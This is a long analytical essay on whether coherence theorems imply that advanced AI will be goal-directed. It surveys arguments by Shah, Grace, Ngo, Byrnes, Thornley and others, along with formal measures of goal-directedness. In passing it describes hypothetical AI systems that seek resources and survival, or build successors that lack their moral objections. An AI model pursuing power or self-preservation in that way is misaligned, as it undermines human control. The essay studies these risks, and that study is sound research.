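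Other readers also took away the stronger claim. *Consequentialists*, a reader's attempt to explain Yudkowsky's ideas, says that he seems to see far-reaching implications in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem that few others see. In a comment on Grace's post, Shah recalled that he used to hear people argue that superintelligent agents will exist, that they will follow principles of rationality and so satisfy the axioms, that they will therefore be expected utility maximisers, and that they will therefore seek power and kill everyone. Shah thought that one of Yudkowsky's talks gives the impression that this argument works, although a careful listener will notice that the AI in the talk is programmed with "objects of concern".

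On balance, the modest reading fits the examples better, but Yudkowsky's prediction about how a powerful AI will look to us depends on an unstated premise about the AI's preferences. On either reading, anyone arguing that coherence leads to danger has to supply this premise.

Shah suspected that the argument was also meant to rule out many proposals for making AI safe. If mathematics requires every superintelligent AI to maximise expected utility, people can influence such an AI only through its utility function. But every policy maximises some utility function, so any proposal that changes what an AI does also changes which utility functions describe it, and the argument doesn't rule it out.

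### World states, resources and useful planners

The most common reply to *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* is that Yudkowsky always meant preferences over states of the world. Shah agrees, but counts this as an extra premise and doubts that it is strong enough. A full description of the world at one instant includes every detail of the AI's memory, so almost any behavior would still fit some sufficiently odd preference over states. To rule this out, the states would have to be coarse and record only features that humans care about.

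Another commenter argued that coherence theorems do have content once someone names a limited resource. A bacterium searching for food has to use its energy efficiently, and a theorem about efficient use could yield falsifiable predictions about it. The hospital example has the same structure, with dollars as the resource. Shah accepted this, saying that when people study a particular system, it is often obvious what the resource is and that the system doesn't care how it gets spent. He was objecting to a more abstract argument that starts only from the system's intelligence.

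About a year after Shah published his post, a reviewer posted a critique beneath it. The reviewer agreed that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behaviour but disagreed that people should therefore build AI without goals. The reviewer argued that powerful AI systems with good goals might be the best defence against those with bad ones, and that defending people would require long, sophisticated plans for acting in the physical world. The reviewer considered the ability to make such plans goal-directed almost by definition. The reviewer thought Shah had instead shown that the theorems use the wrong setting for studying goal-directed agents, and that researchers should look for a better one.

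Shah answered that he no longer believed, if he ever had, that AI safety depends on avoiding goals. He too wanted systems that find actions with good long-term consequences. But he doubted that planning requires the dangerous kind of goal, and gave the example of Google Maps, which plans routes for people to drive and does not try to gain resources. The reviewer replied that Google Maps works inside a model of the world that people gave it, while a generally intelligent system has to build its own, and any sufficiently good model would include the fact that resources are useful. The reviewer added that having humans carry out the plans would not help much, because people who follow a plan they cannot understand are merely acting on the machine's behalf.

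They disagreed about whether engineers could build a generally intelligent planner that does not pursue resources for itself. Shah's proof does not bear on that question, and neither disputed the countermodel.

### What coherence could mean for observed behaviour

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns an agent's preferences at one moment, over options it may never face, while Yudkowsky's prediction is about behaviour that people observe over time. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo looked for a definition of coherence that would connect them and found two candidates.

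Under the first definition, an agent is coherent if its actions fit some fixed assignment of values to states. A traveller might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. This traveller is incoherent under the first definition, having spent $150 to get back to the start. Under the second definition, an agent can have preferences over whole histories, so the traveller may simply like round trips. Yudkowsky presents circular travel as a mistake, so he seems to need the first definition.

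But many ordinary human goals are not preferences over states. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Nobody could tell from the state of the world at one moment whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who try to keep moral rules or act virtuously also care about histories, and almost everyone does this some of the time.

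Dreier points out that two options met on different occasions always differ in some way, which is also a problem for the first definition. The traveller comes back older, perhaps sunburnt and with memories of the trip, so the final state is not quite the same as the first. People ignore such details, but no theorem implies that an AI must. Nor does any theorem imply that an agent must keep the same utility function over time, though Ngo thinks a very capable AI probably would.

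Ngo later added two problems. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent. And if observers do not know an agent's beliefs, they can always find some strange set of beliefs that would make its actions the best available. To avoid all this, a defender would have to say that advanced AI will look coherent about the features humans consider important, given reasonable beliefs and not too much indifference. That may be true, but "important" and "reasonable" are not terms in the theorem, so the proof no longer supports the claim. Ngo preferred to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He has since said that he is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful, though he stands by the post's general argument.

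One commenter proposed treating two histories as the same whenever no process that shapes agents, such as a training method or a company, is likely to distinguish between them. If a robot twitches in the exact random sequence R, nobody who builds robots is likely to care whether it follows R or another random sequence, R′. The two therefore count as the same history, and no utility function can single out R. This rules out Shah's function, but the robot still maximises a function that values R and R′ equally, so the repair also needs Ngo's limit on indifference. Ngo replied that the repair now depends on facts about which goals we expect agents to have. He saw little left for coherence to add if someone has good evidence about those facts.

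### Coherence as a pressure on agents that have some goals

Grace's argument that agents tend to become more goal-directed as they become more coherent rests partly on the claim that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent is coherent. Suppose an assistant program arranges a gym membership for its user. It offers to pay $5 a week, agrees to $7 for a membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership included.

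Someone could write down a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But suppose the program's only aims are for the user to have a good membership and plenty of money, and it weighs these aims differently each time it compares them. Then it is failing by its own standards. If it can notice this and change itself, its behaviour will change, even though an observer could have described the earlier behaviour as ideal under that utility function.

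Grace explains what "inside" means by describing two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we should expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off.

The pressure towards coherence can come from outside the agent. Its builders may correct it, or more consistent rivals may outdo it. Grace expects this pressure to make agents more goal-directed, partly because inconsistency wastes effort. For example, a company that keeps rotating three chief executives may try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. It would get further in some direction if it kept just one of them. But the pressure may be weak, since after hundreds of thousands of years humans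 still make the inconsistent choices between gambles described above.

In the comments, Shah said that Grace had mistaken his target. He agreed that coherence arguments apply to an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, but he denied that intelligence alone shows that an agent cares about anything. He doubted, for instance, that the language model GPT-3 did. Grace then suggested distinguishing weakly having goals from strongly having them. An agent weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. The pressure she describes could move an agent from weak goals to strong ones. Moving from intelligence to weak goals takes a different argument, and Shah considered that step a relatively weak part of the case for AI risk. Grace wrote up this position for AI Impacts, and Shah said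 that it looked good to him.

Part of the misunderstanding came from the looser, everyday sense of "imply". Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, suggested using "entail" in Shah's title instead, and the post's title now does. Fernandez's reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, still has "imply" in its title.

Ngo raised a different objection, that Grace's argument depends on preferences inside the agent, which nobody can yet define without referring to behaviour. Grace partly does this herself in a footnote. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the number reaches zero. A mathematician could prove theorems about health points, and real people do have something like health, but an engineer who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would not know what to build.

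Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such theorems could still be valuable. If someone proved that rational doctors must treat emergency patients as though each had a number of health points, that would be a real advance, even without a definition of damage. Ngo agreed that the theorem might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but said it would still mislead anyone designing a liver. So they disagree mostly about what such theorems can be used for. Grace's argument can support a rough forecast that agents with conflicting aims will become less wasteful, but it doesn't help an engineer tell whether a given neural network has preferences for the pressure to act on.

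### Byrnes's two-part argument

In a recent exchange under Shah's post, a critic wrote that Shah's objection "entirely failed to track" what the original argument was about. The critic imagined an AI whose training grades it on later results. Strategies that go round in circles get lower grades, so training removes them. The critic compared this to natural selection, which has left most animals behaving in daily life as though they ranked their desires. In the critic's view, training would also eliminate a preference that places infinite value on histories full of circular trades, even though one could describe an AI that has it. As evidence, the critic cited a recent hacking incident and argued that AI systems with such arbitrary preferences would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

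Byrnes answered that the argument for danger has two parts:

1. Agents care about outcomes because of X.
2. If agents care about outcomes, then highly competent ones will show instrumental convergence, seeking things such as resources and survival.

Byrnes takes Shah to mean that nobody can leave out the first part. Training on results is a good candidate for X, and developers already train AI this way. But by offering it, the critic supplied the missing premise and did not show that the argument could do without one. Byrnes added that the critic's past writing had tended to assume the first part without argument.

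Byrnes is right about the logic, because the premise that an agent is coherent includes nothing about whether or how people trained it. The critic may also be right that such training is very unlikely to produce Shah's agents, which would make them edge cases for any claim about trained AI. A defender could avoid the gap by defining a coherent agent as one that effectively brings about future outcomes. Goal-directedness would then follow, but Byrnes objects that the argument would be partly circular. The argument would also lose its starting point, because an agent that satisfied all its own preferences would count as incoherent if those preferences were not about outcomes.

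The first part need not require that agents care only about the final state of the world, so the author who wants a thousand years of readers satisfies it. One commenter who finds the coherence arguments useful says that these arguments still work for preferences about several future times or a long stretch of the future. In the commenter's view, they begin to fail only when an agent cares more about its immediate actions than about everything that follows.

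Byrnes himself strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes by default. He also thinks the lack of a proof leaves an important opening for safety research, since people might find a way to build capable systems that also care about other things.

### Three candidates for X

Training on results has the most direct support. In reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, developers often score only the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Suppose an AI gets 1 point for leaving a maze and loses 0.01 for every step. A three-step detour lowers its score by 0.03, so training will tend to remove the detour. But if two corridors are equally long and the AI always takes the left one, the habit doesn't lower its score, so the reward doesn't discourage it. Training on results therefore tends to remove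 preferences over histories that lower the score, but may leave others in place.

Supporting the first part of the argument requires knowing what developers actually reward, and whether the trained system keeps pursuing results in unfamiliar situations or has only learned habits that worked in training. An experimenter could, for example, move the maze's exit and see whether the AI looks for it or walks to the old spot. Shah has said that the success of reinforcement learning made him think goal-directed AI was more likely than he had thought in 2018, though he thought it unclear whether the method always produces goals.

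The second candidate is human demand. People want AI systems that get things done, so companies may build agents that care about outcomes even if safer designs exist. Shah accepts this as a serious argument, and it is compatible with everything in his post. Assessing it requires economic evidence about what customers buy and how much performance they would give up by using something else. The alternatives include planners like Google Maps, which leave the action to humans, and the services that the researcher Eric Drexler has proposed, which work within fixed limits on time and resources. Demand strongly supports the first part if these systems fall far behind, but only weakly if they are nearly as useful and no more expensive. This evidence can also change as the technology does.

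The third candidate is competition between values within a mind. An AI might start out caring a lot about acting honestly and only a little about the distant future. Some people expect that as it became more capable and reflected on its aims, its concern for the future would displace its concern for honesty. Byrnes discusses the idea in a reply to *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* (2024), an essay that asks whether all minds tend to become expected utility maximisers as they get smarter. He has heard the argument that honesty and virtue become vague when examined closely, while the state of the future is easier to pin down, but he is not convinced. An agent that values honesty will judge any plan to change itself by its present values, and a plan to stop valuing honesty would score badly.

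A better argument for this candidate is that concerns about outcomes may pass from one generation of AIs to the next more easily than rules about one's own conduct. An AI that objects to committing murder itself may be willing to build another AI that has no such objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to stay alive has a reason to build successors that want the same. Byrnes replies that some preferences fall between concerns about outcomes and rules about conduct. An AI could want humans to remain in control continuously, starting now, and it would have reason to give its successors that aim. Because this preference is not only about the distant future, he expects it to produce less of the dangerous behaviour, or a weaker form of it.

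Thought experiments are unlikely to settle this, because each side can describe a mind that behaves as it predicts. Useful evidence would come from systems with mixed preferences that can edit themselves or design their successors. Researchers could record which preferences survive several rounds of changes, and whether the result changes as the systems become more capable.

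## Narrower definitions of goal-directedness and their own counterexamples

The claim that advanced AI will care about outcomes is testable only if some possible system would fail the test. Every system passes the test "it maximises some utility function", because Shah's construction uses a utility function that rewards a policy for doing whatever it does. Several researchers have therefore looked for a narrower definition that a twitching robot would fail. We can check each definition by looking for a system that meets it but has no goal, or one that has a goal but doesn't meet it.

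### Utility over final states

The simplest restriction limits what utility can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) let it depend only on the outcome, defined as the state of the world at a fixed final time T. At each step the agent sees the whole state and picks an action, and the state and action determine the next state with no randomness. The agent's policy can depend on the time and the current state, but the agent remembers only what the state contains.

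Suppose a robot is in either a kitchen or a garage and has one move left, which it can use to stay or to change rooms. It has four possible policies:

| Policy | From the kitchen | From the garage | What the utilities must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the kitchen | Stay | Move | Kitchen at least as good as garage |
| Head for the garage | Move | Stay | Garage at least as good as kitchen |
| Always stay | Stay | Stay | Equal |
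| Always move | Move | Move | Equal |

The robot that always stays picks the kitchen over the garage when it starts in the kitchen, so the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the garage. It picks the garage when it starts there, so the garage must also be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The policy therefore fits only a constant utility function, under which every policy is equally good. The same is true of the robot that always moves, which is as close to Shah's twitching robot as a world with two rooms allows.

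The theorem extends this to any number of rooms and steps. Some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value, and these are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link every final state to every other. The proof works backwards from T. The value of a state is the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), where S′ ranges over the states one step from S.

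An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value within reach. If it picks A over B from one place and B over A from another, A and B must have equal values, and so must the final states that the policy goes on to reach from them. A cycle of choices (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X) also forces all three values to be equal. Each such inconsistency adds equations between the utilities of final states. If the equations connect all the final states, only a constant utility function makes the policy optimal. Otherwise, we can group the final states that must have equal utilities, rank the groups by which ones the policy picks over which, and use the ranks as utilities.

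The proof doesn't involve trades or anyone trying to exploit the agent, but it does require that there be no rewards before time T. Wentworth and Lorell agree that Shah's construction works again if rewards can appear at every step. They compare this to an electric field. A physicist can produce any field by placing charges in the right spots, but in empty space away from the charges, a field must satisfy much stricter laws. They think coherence likewise restricts how an agent acts when it is working towards a goal far in the future.

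However, a stone passes this test. A stone in the kitchen can't reach the garage, so it never makes a choice that could be inconsistent, and it maximises every utility function over final states. A system can therefore fit such a function without having a goal.

In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Byrnes found another gap. If the agent always starts in the same state, and no two paths lead to the same place, any path it takes is the best way to reach wherever it ends up. A robot that always starts in the kitchen and stays there looks just like one that prefers kitchens. Wentworth accepted that this was technically correct.

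Another commenter imagined a building where a front door and a side door both lead to prize rooms A and B. A policy that always goes straight ahead reaches A from the front and B from the side, so its choices between the rooms are inconsistent. But if the state includes a record of how the agent got there, "A from the front" and "A from the side" are different final states, and a bonus for having gone straight makes the policy optimal. Maurice's preferences likewise stopped being circular once staying at home counted as two different options.

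Byrnes doubts that this matters much in practice. Because physical processes preserve information, a preference for never using one's little finger might be equivalent to some absurdly complicated preference about air molecules in 2050, but many courses of action can lead to the same measurable outcome. An agent that cared only about what was written in a ledger in 2050 could do as it liked for 25 years and then alter the ledger. If nobody could alter it, Byrnes would say that the agent really had preferences about its conduct and that the ledger was just a way of giving it those preferences.

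The theorem also leaves out uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell say that their proof breaks down completely if the agent can't observe the whole state, and no real agent can. The theorem starts from utilities over outcomes, whereas the usual coherence theorems try to derive utilities from preferences, so it can't supply the missing premise that an AI will care about outcomes.

### Whether a goal helps to predict behaviour

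Another approach allows any utility function, provided it helps predict the system's behaviour. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected utility maximiser. A program that predicts the twitching robot only has to print "twitch" over and over. Treating the robot as a utility maximiser would take a much longer and no more accurate program, which would have to model the world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch and look up which one Shah's function rewards.

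The length of a program depends on the programming language, but Fernandez points out that changing the language changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount. This amount hardly matters for a long record of behaviour, but it can decide the answer for a short one. Also, no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

In Fernandez's more practical version, a system is goal-directed if your own best way of predicting it is to treat it as pursuing a goal. Most people would predict a chess program by asking how they would try to win from its position, even if they could in principle work through its code by hand. Shah, who had suggested something similar in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, thinks this helps explain how people use the concept. But he objects that it proves too much as an argument for AI risk, because many people's best model of their laptop is that it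 is trying to do something, and they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

The laptop is a countermodel to the step from "your best model of it has a goal" to "it is dangerous". It doesn't affect the version about the shortest program, which doesn't depend on what the laptop's owner knows. Another commenter doubted that either version would help engineers, because they would have to work out how a proposed AI behaves to find out whether it is best modelled as a maximiser, and by then they could check directly whether it deceives people.

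Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as either.

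The calculation uses Bayes' rule. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour under the goal-based descriptions, averaged over all the goals under consideration. M_device is the corresponding average for the mechanical descriptions. The goal-based descriptions allow for mistakes, so a system doesn't have to be perfect to count as an agent.

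Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices were rules that determine the next move based on the last move and whatever is directly in front, such as "turn when you meet a wall".

| Behaviour | Better description | How many times more probable it made the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million |
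| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

These results match most people's intuitions, but they depend heavily on which descriptions are considered. In one test the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as a device when each agent had to keep a single goal, and as an agent when goals could change. A triangle that always headed for an empty corner would fit none of the four goals.

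Allowing every computable goal brings back Shah's problem. Orseau and colleagues note that if any device can also be described as an agent with a suitable goal, everything may look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of a goal's description twice in one version of their method, which makes complicated goals far less likely. They didn't test this version, and Xu and Rivera point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) that all of Orseau and colleagues' experiments took place in small grids.

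A wind-up toy is a countermodel even with simple goals. Suppose it repeats a fixed series of moves that happens to be the shortest route to the magenta balloon. If someone moved the balloon, the toy would still go to the old spot. Yet the calculation favours "agent" by the same 940 to 1, because the toy's moves are identical to those of a system that is looking for the balloon. Adding fixed series of moves to the list of devices probably wouldn't change the verdict, since a long series takes more space to write down than the name of a balloon.

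*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, offers a stricter test: an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. The toy fails this test. So does a rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, because it won't grow if someone fits a wider pipe.

### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A researcher first picks a utility function U. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the researcher finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies form a family of predictions, each of which assumes that the system pursues U with a certain degree of success and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. The score is the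 amount by which the best member of the family beats blind guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π′ ranges over the family, D ranges over the system's decisions, n_D is the number of options at decision D, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

In their main example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal chances, and moves one way or the other. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so that its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy with that average also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and it is the best predictor in the family. The calculation is then:

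- Prediction from the goal: 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50
- Blind guess between two options: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change these scores.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because reversing the utility function predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They mention that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

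The measure deals with Shah's construction by letting the researcher decide what utility may depend on. If it may depend on the system's own actions, every policy that doesn't randomise gets the highest possible score, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model by the text it produces. But leaving out actions isn't always enough. Suppose the mouse is replaced with a broken toy that rolls left wherever the cheese is. The toy correctly scores 0 when measured by whether it gets the cheese, but 0.69 when measured by where it ends up. Its final position records its action, and always going left is the only policy that is optimal for a utility function that rewards being on the left. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, which is sensible, but the researcher still has to judge which variables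 to use.

They also ran an experiment in a windy grid with a cliff, where the system had to reach a goal area. When they enlarged the area from one square to three or four, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to between 16 and 19, because success was easier and so weaker evidence of a goal. But when they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. Under the best policy, the system headed for the nearest squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares explained its behaviour better than the goal of reaching any square in the area, for which the policy was optimal.

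### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score measures an objective property of a system. Several of their examples change the story of the mouse:

- There is no cheese, so no policy is better than any other, and wandering about at random looks the same as searching for cheese.
- A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so again random behaviour is as good as the best behaviour.
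- A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any utility function whose value it can't affect. If every policy has the same average utility, the most random policy with that average is blind guessing, and no policy in the family can do better. The result answers the worry that a mouse would count as pursuing cheese that isn't there. It also applies to the stone, as Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it may.

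They are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choice might lead to different states that are equally good. The theorem is stated for decisions with no causal path to the utility, and here there may be one. But the proof only needs all policies to have the same average utility, which they do, so the score is still 0. However, if a researcher doesn't fix the utility function in advance and counts "fell in from the left" and "fell in from the right" as different results, some utility function prefers one of them, and a mouse that always approaches from the left gets a positive score.

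Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks a goal, since every other behaviour would also score 0. They are right, though this differs from their original objection. A hungry mouse that keeps searching an empty grid for cheese has a goal but scores 0 for obtaining it. The measure therefore misses some goals, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that finding no evidence of a goal doesn't show that there is none.

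The theorem doesn't address Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece or any piece, might want to eat it now or keep it for later, or might only want to stop being hungry. If these goals would lead to the same moves in every situation the researcher tries, they predict the mouse's behavior equally well. Swapping the cheese for mozzarella would distinguish some of them, but there are always finer distinctions left to test. In the windy grid, a broad goal area and a narrow one likewise both fit the policy.

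Looking inside the system might help distinguish the toy that repeats its moves from a robot that searches for a balloon, because the two work differently. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of this too. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take too many internal forms to be recognisable. But a network that sorts points into two groups isn't pursuing anything in its surroundings, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether researchers could find the goals of a system that plans.

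### When everything counts as an agent

The same problems arise for groups, such as a company or a network of AI programs. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a group counts as a single agent. They describe each part of a system by its mechanism, the rule by which it responds to other parts. They count a mechanism as an agent with a given utility function if, whatever the other mechanisms are, its response is rational by some chosen standard, such as maximising expected utility.

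Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this makes everything an agent, because every response maximises a constant utility function. They write that such a function makes no false predictions only because it makes no real predictions. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behaviour also changes between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock in the pipe and the toy with its fixed series of moves.

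This definition doesn't exclude a door hinge that becomes stiffer in a wetter climate. The hinge's response to a push depends on the weather, and every response is equally good under a constant utility function, so the hinge meets both conditions. To exclude it, the definition would also have to require that the utility function isn't constant and that the mechanism could have scored lower on it.

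Their simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens avoids this problem by restricting the utility function. The citizens vote on how much pollution to allow, and the model treats each country as a single agent whose utility follows a fixed formula with three adjustable numbers. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and used the model to predict the new pollution levels. When countries used the median vote, the model's error was 89% lower than the error from predicting no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model's error was 9% higher than that baseline. If the utility function had been unrestricted, the description could not have failed in this way, so its success with the median vote would not have been evidence that a country acts as a single agent.

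### What a definition has to exclude

To avoid these counterexamples, a definition has to limit the possible goals before anyone looks at the system's behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* likewise lists a restricted space of goals as the first property of goal-directed systems. The possible goals can't include the system's own actions or states that merely record those actions, because then the toy that rolls left would have a goal. The system must also be able to affect how well it does, which rules out the stone.

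To exclude the wind-up toy, a definition must also require that the system would act differently if other actions led to the goal. Suppose someone rewires a thermostat so that its "heat" signal starts an air conditioner. The thermostat will keep sending the signal while the room gets colder, so it fails this condition. But AlphaGo's network also fails once its training is over. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep trying to surround more. The network passes if we count the training process as part of the system, since training under the new rules would have produced a different network. But then the thermostat also passes if we count the engineers, who would have wired it differently. A definition therefore has to specify who or what may do the adapting, and over what period.

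A mouse that learns a new route when someone moves its cheese counts as goal-directed under any of these definitions. One commenter on Fernandez's post thought this was the right result, and that a definition would fail only if it also implied that mice are dangerous.

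## Agents with incomplete preferences that avoid sure losses

Shah accepts that a superintelligent agent will look like an expected utility maximiser and denies only that it must therefore have goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the argument one step earlier. Writing in 2023 as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, he summarises that step as follows:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can describe it as an expected utility maximiser.
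2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore we will be able to describe them as expected utility maximisers.

Thornley argues that no theorem shows this, and he describes an agent as a countermodel. The agent's preferences are incomplete, so no utility function fits them, yet it never pursues a dominated strategy. In this section, an outcome is what the agent ends up with, such as an object or a sum of money. The section returns to histories only at the end, to explain how Thornley and Shah can both be right.

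### What the theorems say

Researchers who make this argument usually cite one or more of these results:

| Result | What it says | Does it assume completeness? | Does it mention sure losses or dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | Preferences over lotteries fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Yes, as an axiom | No |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also works out the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Yes, as an axiom | No |
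| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose if and only if its degrees of belief break certain rules, such as the laws of probability | It restricts beliefs and leaves preferences alone | Yes |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probabilities that rule out no possible circumstance | Yes | Yes |

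The complete class theorem comes closest to premise 1, because it links dominated policies to expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

Several readers thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any theorem that derives a property of an agent from sensible principles, which includes all these results. One reader compared his title to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because some voting systems don't meet their assumptions. This objection applies only to his title because, as Thornley answered, premise 1 is false whatever people choose to call a coherence theorem.

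The same reader suspected that nobody holds the position Thornley was attacking, since researchers know that an agent's inconsistencies may never come up in practice. Thornley replied that he was denying even the weak claim that every agent who isn't an expected utility maximiser would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a favourite between two options in two different ways, only one of which is indifference, and that we can distinguish them by adding a small bonus to one option. He is replying to the thought that completeness may seem too obvious to need an argument, because an agent that must choose between two options will take one of them, and we can call it indifferent if it has no favourite.

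Suppose someone has no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to one pot, they will prefer that pot. They were indifferent between the pots, so any improvement to one, however small, makes them prefer it. Now suppose they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, they may still have no preference. If so, they have a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to one option.

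An agent that is indifferent between two options likes each at least as much as the other. An agent with a preferential gap likes neither option at least as much as the other, and so violates the completeness axiom.

Let A be the egg with the extra dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent strictly prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between B and each of the others. No utility function fits these preferences. Treating the gaps as ties would require u(A) = u(B) and u(A−) = u(B), and therefore u(A) = u(A−), but the agent prefers A to A−.

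### The money pump for completeness

A money pump is a series of offers that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one for agents with preferential gaps. The agent starts with A and knows both offers in advance:

- Node 1: keep A, or swap it for B and go on to node 2.
- Node 2: keep B, or swap it for A−.

At node 1 the agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may swap A for B. At node 2 it doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may swap B for A−. If it makes both swaps, its strategy is dominated, because it ends up with A− (the egg without the dollar) when it could have kept A (the egg with the dollar).

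Yudkowsky gave a similar argument in a comment on Thornley's post. He said he would swap any two goods between which an agent had no preference, in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he expected the agent not to object.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to lose the dollar. It could refuse either swap without going against any preference, and one refusal is enough to avoid the loss. Thornley therefore gives the agent a policy of never choosing anything that it strictly disprefers to an option it has already turned down. If the agent gives up A for B at node 1, the policy rules out A− at node 2, because A− is worse than A. The agent then keeps the album, which is no worse by its own standards because it had no preference between the album and the egg alone. Under this policy, it always ends up with A or B.

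The policy could cause trouble elsewhere if it made the agent choose against its preferences. Thornley proves that it won't, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance what offers it will get.
- It can reason backwards, by working out what it would choose later and using this to decide what to do now.

Suppose the agent has turned down X and now faces Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent has to take Z. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But it prefers X to Y, so by transitivity it would also prefer X to Z, and both remaining options would be worse than X. An agent that knew the offers and could reason backwards would have taken X, so this conflict can't arise.

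### Objections to the policy

Under Thornley's policy, the agent's choice at node 2 depends on an option that is no longer available. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a 2022 book on money pumps, holds that a rational choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach. On this view, taking A− at node 2 is not a mistake in itself, because A is no longer available. Yet the two swaps together are a mistake, so the error must lie in the first one. Gustafsson infers that an agent should take A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B. He uses this rule to build a stronger money pump, in which the agent cannot avoid a loss.

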